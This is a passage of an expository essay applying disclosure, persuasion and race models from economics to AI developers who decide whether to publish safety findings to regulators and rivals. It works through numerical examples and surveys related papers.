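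When there is no cost, A publishes exactly the findings it would publish alone. B's report updates the belief that the regulator formed from A's report. Whatever B reports, a higher starting belief always leads to a higher final one, so A wants the starting belief to be as high as possible.

### What each developer expects the other's report to do

The results with costs depend on a theorem that Kartik, Lee and Suen call "information validates the prior", which they prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019). It concerns two people, Anne and Bob, who start with different beliefs but agree on how a test works. Anne expects the test to move Bob's belief towards hers on average, and a more informative test to move it further. Bob expects the same of Anne's belief.

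For example, A thinks a method is safe with probability 0.3, while the regulator thinks 0.5. A test that is right 80% of the time in either state would move the regulator's belief to 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a fail. The regulator considers the two results equally likely, so it expects its belief to stay at 0.5 on average. But A thinks the chance of a pass is only 38%, so it expects the regulator's belief to average 0.43. This average drops to 0.37 with a test that is right 90% of the time, and to 0.3, A's own belief, with a perfect test.

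In the disclosure game, hiding a finding creates a disagreement of this kind. Suppose the disclosure cost is 0.1. A lone developer at the threshold believes the method is safe with probability 0.518, but if it stays silent, the regulator's belief is 0.418. The gap equals the disclosure cost, so publishing is just worthwhile. If B also reports, A expects B's report to move the regulator's belief towards 0.518 even if A stays silent, raising it to about 0.429 on average. This makes silence more attractive to A, while publishing is worth no more than before, so A now withholds the finding.

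A concealment cost reverses the disagreement between developer and regulator. If A is the only developer and hides a finding at its threshold of 0.318, the regulator's belief is too optimistic, at 0.418. With a second developer, B, A expects B's report to lower that belief to about 0.406. Hiding the finding is then no longer worth the cost, so A publishes it.

B's aims don't change the direction of these effects. Even if B wanted the regulator to reject the method, A would expect B's report to correct some of the regulator's error. The effect therefore differs from free-riding, in which one developer leaves the other to produce a result they both want. The effect would be strongest if B's report nearly settled the question. A would then expect the regulator to end up close to A's own belief whatever A did, so A would publish or hide its findings depending on which was less burdensome.

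A developer's payoff is proportional to the regulator's belief, and no reporting policy can change the average of that belief. Before it has found anything, a developer therefore cares only about its expected costs. It would gain from a binding promise never to publish if disclosure were costly, or to publish everything if concealment were costly. Each developer could make such a promise alone, so the gain does not require coordination.

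### When a second developer harms the regulator

With a concealment cost, the regulator always gains from a second developer, because it gets new evidence and the first developer also publishes more. With a disclosure cost, the regulator still gets new evidence, but the first developer publishes less. In the uniform example, the new evidence easily outweighs the reduced publication. If the regulator gives a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), and its loss is the squared error, adding the second developer reduces its expected loss from about 0.224 to 0.201.

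The result can also reverse, even if the developers have opposite aims. In an example by Kartik and colleagues, the prior probability of safety is 0.5 and each developer holds a finding with probability 0.8. Of these findings, 30% are conclusive, and the rest put the probability of safety at 0.3 or 0.7. Publishing reduces a developer's payoff by 0.36. If A is alone and wants approval, it publishes conclusive evidence of safety and also findings of 0.7. Publishing a 0.7 gives A a payoff of 0.34, while silence would give it 0.307, the regulator's estimate of the probability of safety when A publishes nothing.

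Suppose B joins and wants the method rejected. In the only equilibrium, each developer publishes only conclusive evidence for its own side. If neither publishes, the regulator's belief stays at 0.5. If A holds a finding of 0.7, it knows that B is unlikely to have proof of danger, so it expects the regulator's belief to average 0.464 if it stays silent, which is better than the 0.34 it would get by publishing. The regulator gains B's occasional proof of danger but loses A's moderate evidence, and its expected loss rises from 0.186 to 0.190.

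Lowering the cost of publishing can also make the regulator worse off. If the cost is 0.38 in this example, there is an equilibrium in which B publishes nothing and A publishes as if it were alone, which brings the regulator's loss back down to 0.186. If the cost falls to 0.36, B starts publishing too and the regulator's loss rises.

The harm in these examples is only about 2%, and the cost of publishing is more than a third of what a developer would gain if the regulator went from being certain of danger to being certain of safety. The examples show that a second developer can do harm, but they give no reason to think the harm is common or large. If publishing cost an AI developer that much, a regulator would probably do better to make concealment costly too, since only the difference between the two costs matters.

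Other sources of information can affect a developer in the same way. If an outside evaluator gives the regulator some evidence for free, for example, A may withhold more when it has a disclosure cost. Kartik and colleagues note that a receiver might therefore prefer to commit in advance not to collect such evidence. The effect also holds when the developers report in turn. If A reports before a better-informed B, it publishes less with a disclosure cost and more with a concealment cost.

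These predictions assume that a developer's payoff is proportional to the regulator's belief. The result without costs holds for any payoff that rises strictly with that belief, but Kartik and colleagues show that the results with costs can reverse if the payoff falls very steeply as belief nears zero, as it might for a developer that a near-certain finding of danger would ruin. Their results also don't cover the approve-or-reject payoff, which is flat except for a single jump. Using the model to predict what a particular developer will do therefore requires knowing how much it gains or loses at different levels of trust.

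### Identical findings

Two developers may hold the same finding, for example because the same researcher wrote to both. Kartik and colleagues consider this case in an appendix, where there is only one finding and each developer has it with a given probability, independently of the other. Adding a second developer then changes disclosure even when there is no cost.

If both developers want approval, they behave like one developer that is more likely to be informed. In the uniform example, at least one of them holds the finding with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a single developer, which lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.33. The regulator finds it harder to believe that both have found nothing, so it is more suspicious of silence.

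This effect depends on how correlated the developers' discoveries are. If each still has a 0.5 chance of holding the finding but they always learn it together, the probability that at least one holds it drops back to 0.5, and the threshold returns to 0.41. Two developers with the same interests can therefore hide more if they tend to learn the same things at the same time, because one developer's ignorance makes the other's more believable.

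If the developers have opposite interests, each publishes less than it would alone. In the uniform example, A publishes findings above 0.5 and B publishes those below. When neither publishes, the regulator's estimate stays at 0.5 because A is as likely to be hiding bad news as B is to be hiding good news. Silence then hurts A less, so A withholds findings between 0.41 and 0.5 that it would publish if it were alone.

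The table compares these cases when there is no cost, again using the regulator's expected squared error. Without any findings, the error would be 0.25.

| Developers and findings | A publishes findings above | Regulator's expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 0.41 | 0.224 |
| Both want approval, independent findings | 0.41 | 0.200 |
| Both want approval, identical findings | 0.33 | 0.204 |
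| Opposite aims, identical findings | 0.50 | 0.208 |

In the uniform example, the regulator does at least as well with both developers as with one, although Kartik and colleagues infer from the reduced disclosure that some receivers would prefer to hear from only one of two opposed senders. The finding has a 50% chance of reaching the regulator whether it is good or bad, because one of the developers always wants it known. The regulator could therefore recover exactly what A alone would have told it by ignoring every finding below 0.41.

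The last two rows also show that a regulator can learn more from two developers with the same aim than from two opponents. *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2013) studies experts who may or may not know the state of the world, and who can feign ignorance but cannot misreport. It finds that the judge may do best when the experts have identical but extreme agendas, and that making one expert more likely to be informed can leave the judge worse off. According to Kartik and colleagues, adding an expert can also harm the judge in that model, but only if the experts' preferences are not monotonic, as when an expert wants the judge to hold a middling belief.

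This differs from the licence race, in which opposed developers who could run any test revealed everything. It also differs from Milgrom and Roberts's result for opposed parties, because here each developer can plausibly claim to have found nothing. If both were certain to hold the finding, their opposed interests would again lead to full disclosure, because one of them would always publish it.

A disclosure cost makes opposed developers with identical findings more reluctant still. Publication changes the regulator's belief only if the other developer stays silent. Each developer's threshold must therefore differ from the regulator's belief after mutual silence by

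*c* / Pr(the other developer stays silent).

With a cost of 0.1, the uniform example has an equilibrium in which A publishes findings above 0.6 and B publishes findings below 0.4, so neither publishes anything in between. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019) studies opposed parties of this kind and finds that they typically don't reveal everything. The decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one party from reporting, or by letting the parties talk first if this leads them to a more informative equilibrium.

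To apply these models to two AI developers, a regulator would have to know whether their findings are independent or identical. Two safety teams that separately study the same training method may have nearly independent findings, while two teams that receive the same outside report have identical ones. We can learn little from the models about the cases in between. Kartik and colleagues say that a general analysis of findings that are correlated even given the true level of safety appears intractable, because a developer that hides a finding then disagrees with the regulator about both safety and what the other developer is likely to report.

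### The incentive to look

Developers also decide how hard to search for findings. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) models a sender that can invest in a search for evidence before deciding whether to publish it. The decision-maker cannot see how hard the sender searched or whether it found anything. The sender's payoff is again proportional to the decision-maker's belief. If the sender had to publish everything, searching could not change that belief on average, so the sender would have no reason to invest in a search.

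Suppose the prior is 0.5, evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and hiding bad evidence carries a penalty of 0.1. Publishing bad evidence lowers the regulator's belief to 0.2. If the regulator thinks the developer had a 50% chance of finding something, silence lowers the belief only to 0.4 even when the developer always hides bad evidence, so the developer always hides it. If that chance is 90%, always hiding bad evidence would leave the belief at only 0.25 after silence, and the gain over publishing would be smaller than the penalty. In equilibrium the developer then hides bad evidence 44% of the time.

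Xu and Suen show that a heavier penalty for hiding findings can lead the sender, here the developer, to hide more of what it finds. The penalty reduces what the developer gains from searching, so it searches less. The regulator knows this and is less suspicious of silence, so the developer gains more by hiding.

A second developer with independent findings has a similar effect. Each developer would hide less if it searched as much as before. But each has less influence on the regulator, so each searches less, and Xu and Suen find that the decision-maker (here, the regulator) can end up worse off than with a single sender (here, one developer). AI developers have other reasons to test, such as fixing faults before customers encounter them, so these incentives should matter most for hazards that a developer would not otherwise need to understand.

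### Choosing a test with inside knowledge

A developer that already knows something about its model may still have to choose a formal test. The regulator can then learn from both the choice and the result. Perez-Richet (2014), Hedlund (2017) and Glynia's *Essays on Information Economics* (2022) all study persuasion by a sender with private information.

In the approve-or-reject example, the best test for an uninformed developer passes every safe model and 3/7 of unsafe ones, and a pass leaves the regulator just willing to approve. A developer that already knows its model is safe loses nothing by choosing a decisive test, because the model is certain to win approval, but one that knows its model is unsafe needs the weaker test above to have any chance.

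If even a tenth of the developers with safe models choose the decisive test, the group choosing the weak test contains a slightly higher share of unsafe models. A pass on the weak test then leaves the regulator's belief that a model is safe at about 0.47 instead of 0.5, and the regulator rejects the model. The other developers with safe models must now choose the decisive test too to win approval, and only developers with unsafe models have a reason to avoid it. This is the same unraveling as before, except that the regulator is now suspicious of a weak test instead of silence. A developer's choice would reveal less if it had only a vague suspicion about its model, and the regulator could infer nothing from the choice of a weak test if no better one existed.

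## What happens when the rival learns from the disclosure?

A disclosure can also change how quickly and carefully the second developer builds its own model. The analysis so far has let that developer respond only by changing what it discloses. If A publishes a finding to satisfy a regulator, B may slow down, speed up or decide that A is exaggerating.

### Learning how capable the rival is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, addresses the same question for AI. The model applies to two developers if they too can trade safety for speed.

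Each player has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance one for one, so the player's performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner then puts its technology to use. With probability *s* it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves both players with 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η, the enmity between them, measures how much a player minds losing. The chance that A wins is

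1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *g*)),

where *g* is A's performance minus B's. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is a coin flip, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win.

Suppose the capabilities are public and equal. A player that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4, and winning is worth η*s* more than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it wins half the time and its technology is now less likely to work. The equilibrium is where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = 2/(*m*η), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the model's solutions for η = 0.9 and different leads of A over B.

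| A's lead in capability | Safety of A and B, *m* = 5 | Disaster, *m* = 5 | Safety of A and B, *m* = 10 | Disaster, *m* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.44, 0.44 | 56% | 0.22, 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.36 | 41% | 0.53, 0.18 | 53% |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.34 | 10% | 0.99, 0.21 | 9% |

Publishing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the gap it reveals. Players who learn they are close cut safety drastically, while a player who learns it is far ahead can be careful. The trailing player is careless however large or small the gap, but it rarely wins.

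In the private case, each player knows only its own capability. Stronger players choose more safety, and weaker ones take more risk because they expect to be behind. In the unknown case, players don't even know their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this case is never riskier than the private one.

The three cases can be compared in an extreme race where the better performer always wins, η is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. When capabilities are unknown, both players choose full safety and there is no disaster. When they are private, each player sets *s* at half its own capability, and the probability of disaster is 33%. When they are public, the leader sets *s* equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and the probability is 42%. Public information is worse than private information here because any two players who are close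 in capability will choose low safety, even if both are strong, whereas in the private case the winner is dangerous only if both players are weak.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in 2016 that public information could be more dangerous than private information, in a model where the better performer always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on decisiveness (*m*), the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner. In their simulation with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is riskier than private when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and close rivals who can see each other soon become more careful. Weak players who can't see their rival change their behaviour much less.

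They advise making capabilities public when research is uncertain, as it tends to be early in a field, and being wary of doing so near the end. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which may describe AI developers who improve on their last model by known methods. But they concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, so we can't use their model to determine which side of the threshold two particular developers are on.

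Emery-Xu and colleagues use two historical cases to illustrate the opposing effects, though not to test the model. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented that race. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch revealed that the two countries were closer than American officials had believed, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later.

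The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the developer that comes second usually releases its AI model too. In an extension, the loser's safety level counts as well. Each player then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the risk rises. With η = 1 and unknown capabilities, if both players' safety levels count equally, each player chooses half the safety it would if only the winner's level counted, unless the cap at full safety binds.

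### Learning about a danger instead

All of this concerns information about capabilities, from which a player learns where it stands in the race. Disclosing a safety finding can affect a rival quite differently, because the rival learns how dangerous the technology is.

Suppose, as an extension of the same model, that a method both developers use has a flaw that halves the chance that their technology works, whatever the level of *s*. If A discovers the flaw and publishes it, each developer's expected payoff from every choice halves, so neither has a reason to choose differently. If they are equally capable, with *m* = 10 and η = 0.5, both keep their safety level at 0.4. The probability of disaster is 80% instead of the 60% they had believed, and disclosure does not reduce it.

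If the flaw is only in A's technology and A keeps the finding to itself, A raises its safety level to 0.53 because winning is worth less to it. B stays at 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 63%. If A instead tells B, both know that A will try less hard to win. This lets B raise its safety level to 0.65, which makes A willing to raise its own to 0.78. The probability of disaster falls to 40%, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.21 to 0.34. In this model, disclosure slows the race when the risk is specific to one developer and leaves it unchanged when the two share the risk equally.

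The result for a shared flaw depends on the assumptions that someone must win the race and use the technology, so the developers can't call it off, and that the flaw reduces safety proportionally and has no known fix. If the finding included a fix, both developers could achieve the same level of safety with less effort, and they would probably choose to be safer.

Still, a shared danger may fail to restrain players in other models too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which players race to deploy early even though the expected outcome, allowing for the risk, is negative. A player that waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to any disaster its rival causes. The paper proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, which raises the cost of moving first, and sharing the prize, which reduces the gain from doing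 so.

Developers can also learn about a shared risk by watching what happens to a rival's product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms whose technologies have positively correlated risks. Each firm can deploy in the first period or wait and run beta tests, which detect danger imperfectly. Deployment reveals whether the technology is safe, and an unsafe one can be withdrawn in the second period. A firm that deploys first gains a larger market share.

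Correlation between the safety of the two firms' technologies makes a premature rush more likely, because a firm whose technology is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain from deploying first. But correlation also lets a firm learn about its own technology from its rival's experience. If the correlation is perfect and beta tests are imprecise, one firm or both may hold back to let the other take the risk, even when their joint profit would be highest if both deployed. The information in this game comes from deployment, but published test results could have a similar effect. If B could learn most of what it wanted to know about its own model from A's report, it would have less reason to pay for tests.

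The line between capability and safety findings is also less clear in practice than in the game-theoretic models. If A reports that its model can help design a pathogen, B learns of a danger, but also learns how capable A's model is in biology. If B had thought it was level with A, or far behind, it might respond more to the capability than to the warning.

### Slowing down only if the rival does

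Often a developer can slow down, and would be willing to if its rival did too. A two-by-two example shows how a shared finding can matter in such cases. Suppose a hazard exists with probability 0.5, and each developer chooses whether to race or slow down. The market is worth 6. Developers who move at the same pace split it, and a lone racer takes all of it. If the hazard exists and either developer races, there is a two-thirds chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both. The table gives A's expected payoff first.

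| | No hazard, B slows | No hazard, B races | Hazard, B slows | Hazard, B races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither developer knows whether the hazard exists, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival slows, racing is worth 4 on average and slowing is worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 and slowing is worth 0.

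Suppose A alone finds proof of the hazard. B will race because it hasn't seen the proof. A gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it slows down, so A also races, and the finding changes nothing. If both see the proof and each knows the other has seen it, both can slow down and get 3 each. Neither would then gain by racing, since a developer that races while its rival slows down gets only 2. A therefore has a selfish reason to show B its proof. But A would still race if it thought B would probably race, so each developer needs some confidence that the other has seen the finding and will slow down because of it.

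Two heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

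Their model shows when two firms can stop without one. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The hazard comes only from further development, so a firm that stops keeps the profits it already earns. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium development stops no later than the point where the hazard rate equals the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it continued alone. Suppose that growth rate is 20% a year, and a finding raises both firms' estimate of the hazard rate from 15% to 25% a year. If the result is applied from that moment on, both firms would stop immediately. The shared danger leads them to stop because each can keep its current profits and expect its rival to stop too.

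Each firm then needs to know about the danger and to see how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help. When each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, quick detection gives it a reason to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, improving detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection becomes fast enough.

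In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a constant speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose two equally advanced firms would see their profits grow at 20% a year if both raced and at 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If racing carried a constant hazard of disaster, both would prefer pacing once that hazard exceeded 10% a year, the difference between the two growth rates. But at intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so a finding that proved the danger would make restraint possible but not certain. Pacing is also harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden inside the firm for some time before deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

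Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about public capabilities, which seems to conflict with this, comes from a model in which players choose a safety level once and can't react to each other's choice. When players can respond to each other over time, each can make its own restraint depend on its rival's, but only if it knows what the rival is doing.

Sharing capability findings may also slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the hazard its research adds, so the labs slow to the pace they would choose together. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, and a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. Auditing safety without limiting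 speed doesn't slow the race in this model, because a lab still gains as much from moving faster. Two developers that shared every safety finding but no capability findings might therefore still race.

### Designing information for players who act

The receivers of a disclosure now include a rival whose best action depends on what others do. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, provide a general way to find out what any disclosure could achieve in such a game. They separate the basic game, which consists of the players' possible actions, the states, the payoffs and the common prior, from the information structure, which describes the signals each player receives. They then hold the basic game fixed and ask what could happen in equilibrium if the players might receive signals beyond those they already have.

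*Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) describes the Bayes correlated equilibria of a static game as covering all the outcomes that one can induce by varying the players' information. Each equilibrium is a rule by which a hypothetical mediator, who knows the state, privately recommends an action to each player. Everyone knows the rule, and no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation, given what they can infer from it. One can therefore find the achievable outcomes by checking which rules the players would obey, without examining every possible test and report.

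In the two-by-two example, A obeys a recommendation to slow down if

Pr(hazard, both slow) ≥ Pr(hazard, only A slows) + 3 × Pr(no hazard, A slows).

If the hazard exists, slowing raises A's payoff by 1 when B also slows and lowers it by 1 when B races. If the hazard doesn't exist, slowing lowers A's payoff by 3 whatever B does. The same holds for B with the names reversed.

Suppose a mediator wants both developers to slow down as often as possible. It can recommend slowing whenever the hazard exists, which has probability 1/2. The condition then allows both to slow without a hazard with probability at most 1/6, so no signal, public or private, can get both to slow more than two-thirds of the time. A public warning achieves this if it is issued whenever there is a hazard and in a third of the cases when there is none. This is the prosecutor's strategy from the one-developer game, applied to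 two receivers. Here, a little exaggeration makes both developers better off than they would be with no information. After a warning, the probability of a hazard is 3/4, the lowest at which either developer would slow down, so with any more false alarms neither would respond to the warning.

The method identifies which outcomes information can make possible, but it doesn't predict which will happen. In this example, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, with or without a hazard, so both developers racing is an equilibrium that no disclosure can rule out. Something else, such as an agreement or a visible pause, has to convince each developer that the other will slow down. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* extends the method to games that unfold over time, where a designer can also choose how much players learn about each other's past actions.

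Two developers who each choose what to disclose are both information designers. In *Interactive Information Design*, Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2021) study several designers who each try to influence a set of agents. They prove that an equilibrium always exists under fairly general conditions on the available tests. When all information is public, any equilibrium of a simple game with only as many messages as states is still an equilibrium when designers can send richer messages. An analyst can therefore start by modeling short public verdicts, and the equilibria found there will still hold when developers can publish longer reports.

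*Interactive Information Design* also covers designers who each inform their own group of agents, as a developer might brief its own business customers in private. Each designer then effectively chooses one of the Bayes correlated equilibria possible within its group. But these designers only supply information, whereas an AI developer also takes part in the race, so it may want to mislead its rival to get ahead.

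### Warnings that a rival may not believe

This temptation can be strong. In the two-by-two example, if there is no hazard and A can frighten B into slowing down, A takes the whole market and gets 6 instead of 3. A therefore wants to warn B whether or not the hazard exists, so a warning that B can't check is cheap talk, and both developers keep racing even when the warning is true.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. According to the abstract, evidence of an imminent risk will not be enough to motivate collective action if rivals suspect that the evidence overstates the risk.

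One of the paper's results is a "hysteresis trap," in which labs set their thresholds for acting on a risk too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated safety action. The two-by-two example contains a simpler version of this fear. Whenever there is any chance of a hazard, the developers would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. But when the probability of a hazard is below 3/4, each would rather race whatever the other does, because if only one slows down, it loses the market to the other. A warning that raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore not change either developer's choice.

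The paper also finds that disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the shared evidence. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the hazard exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. One alarming result raises B's probability of a hazard from 0.5 to 0.8, which is enough for B to slow down if it expects A to do the same. But suppose B suspects that A ran the test twice and would have shown an alarming result if it got at least one. The result then raises B's probability only to about 0.73, and B keeps racing. A regulator has the same worry about a developer that publishes only its favourable private tests, but here the selected results are the alarming ones. A developer that wants its rival to act on a warning would do better to publish every run, including the reassuring ones.

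According to the abstract, a warning can be as credible as possible only if rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. The example shows roughly how close. Suppose that B can check A's warning, and that the check exposes a false warning with probability *v* and never rejects a true one. If A always warns and the check finds nothing wrong, B's probability of a hazard is 1/(2 − *v*). This reaches 3/4, the level at which B slows down, when *v* is 2/3, so the check must be able to catch at least two in three false warnings. B is more likely to manage that for a prompt it can try on A's released model than for behaviour that A saw only in training, which may be where the most serious warnings come from.

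The paper also assesses how well current early warning systems resist strategic manipulation. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. With a common scoring procedure, a rival could more easily see how a lab arrived at a warning, but it would still need access to the evidence behind the score.

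## How much correlation does coordinated disclosure need?

Two developers with the same bad finding may both keep quiet because neither wants to be the only one to admit it, even when both would gain from disclosing it together. Before disclosing, each would need to be fairly sure that the other has the finding too, and a small game shows how sure. The game's payoffs are invented, so its numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

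### The threshold

Suppose a developer that has a bad finding can disclose it or stay silent, without knowing whether its rival has it too. If both disclose, each gains *b*, perhaps because the regulator gives them credit for candour and treats the problem as industry-wide. A developer that discloses alone loses *k*, because customers leave for the rival. A developer that stays silent gets 0, and one without the finding has nothing to disclose.

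Let *r* be the probability that the rival holds the finding, given that the developer does. If the rival discloses whenever it can, disclosing is worth *r* × *b* − (1 − *r*) × *k*. Joint disclosure is therefore an equilibrium only if

*r* ≥ *k*/(*b* + *k*).

With *b* = 2 and *k* = 3, each developer must be at least 60% sure that the other has the finding. If each finds the problem with probability 0.2, and ρ is the correlation between their discoveries, then

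*r* = 0.2 + 0.8ρ,

so the correlation must be at least 0.5. If the discoveries were independent, *r* would be only 0.2 and disclosing would lose 2 on average.

The requirement rises with the penalty for disclosing alone.

| Loss from disclosing alone (*k*) | Required probability that the rival holds the finding | Required correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
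| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

A regulator that protected lone disclosers could therefore do as much for coordinated disclosure as a large increase in correlation. The required correlation is slightly higher when findings are rarer. If each developer finds the problem only 5% of the time, it is 0.58 at *k* = 3.

The required correlation also depends on the payoff to a developer that has the finding but stays silent while its rival discloses. If the silent developer gains customers worth 1, the required correlation rises to 0.69. If it gains more than 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no correlation is high enough. But if the public suspects the silent developer, and this lowers its payoff by 1, a correlation of 0.38 is enough.

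Two developers of unequal skill may be unable to reach the threshold at all, because the one more likely to find a problem has less reason to expect that the other has found it too. If A finds the problem 40% of the time and B only 10%, B holds the finding in at most a quarter of the cases in which A does. A then stays silent however correlated their discoveries are, and B, expecting this, stays silent too.

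Many findings can also stay secret even when the average correlation meets the requirement. Suppose half of each developer's findings come from outsiders who always write to both companies, and half from its own independent research. The correlation is 0.5, which is just enough. But a developer that knows where a finding came from will be certain that its rival has the outsiders' findings and only 20% sure that it has any one of the others. It will disclose the outsiders' findings and hide the half that came from its own research.

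Even perfect correlation does not guarantee disclosure. If B never discloses, A loses 3 by disclosing and nothing by staying silent, so joint silence is an equilibrium at every correlation. A higher correlation only reduces how much each developer must trust the other. At a correlation of 0.5, A must be certain that B will disclose if B holds the finding. At 0.75, A must be 75% sure, and at 1, 60% sure.

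### Why both must know that both know

Suppose both developers hold a finding and A knows that B does, but B thinks A probably doesn't. B will stay silent. A can work this out, so it stays silent too, even though it knows B has a finding. Letting B know that A holds the finding would help, but A would then have to know that B had learned this, and so on.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that this regress can prevent coordination altogether. In the game, two players want to coordinate on an action that benefits them only in certain circumstances, and only one of them learns what the circumstances are. To adapt the game to this example, suppose only A can discover the problem. When it does, its computer automatically sends the finding to B, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance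 of being lost.

If A has sent the finding and received no confirmation, either its message or B's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, since B replies only if the message arrives. A therefore puts the chance that B has the finding at 49.7%, which is below 60%, so it stays silent. Suppose instead that B received the finding and replied, but heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that B's reply got lost, in which case A will stay silent for the reason just given, so B stays silent too. The same argument applies after any number of further messages. Both developers may know about the problem, know that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, and still neither discloses.

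The argument requires *k* to be at least *b*, so that being about 50% sure is not enough. It also depends on the confirmations. If A's computer sent the finding once and B's sent no confirmation, A would be 99% sure that B had it, and B would know that A did. Both could then disclose. Two developers would therefore do better to agree beforehand that one notice is enough than to keep exchanging assurances, though that agreement may be difficult to reach. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and that it may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

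A third party can avoid the regress by informing both developers in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gives an example in which a mediator does this, and the players coordinate as long as the chance of a message failing stays below a limit set by the payoffs. With this section's payoffs, an outside researcher who wrote separately to A and B could make joint disclosure possible even if each message had a 40% chance of getting lost, because a developer that received one would still be 60% sure that its rival had also received one.

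### An intermediary that publishes only matching reports

A trusted third party can also remove the risk of disclosing alone. Each developer reports its findings to the third party, which publishes a finding only if both have reported it. A developer that reports then gains 2 if its rival reports too and loses nothing if it doesn't, so it is willing to report at any correlation.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes this arrangement for victims of sexual harassment, who may be willing to support someone else's complaint but not to make the first one. The escrow agent forwards an allegation only after receiving a set number of others against the same person. Accusers don't know whether an earlier allegation exists, so matching details are also better evidence than they would be if the second accuser had read about the first allegation. Matching reports from two developers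 would be more credible for the same reason.

Correlation still determines how much the public learns, because the intermediary holds back anything that only one developer has found. The table gives the chance that the public learns of the problem when each developer finds it 20% of the time. The middle column assumes that the developers disclose whenever joint disclosure is an equilibrium.

| Correlation | Developers publish for themselves | Intermediary publishes only matches |
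| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The intermediary helps when the developers would otherwise stay silent, and does harm when they would have disclosed anyway. The developers prefer it in both cases. At a correlation of 0.75, a developer with a finding expects to gain 1 by publishing it and 1.6 by going through the intermediary, so a regulator should not take the developers' support for the intermediary as evidence that the public would learn more.

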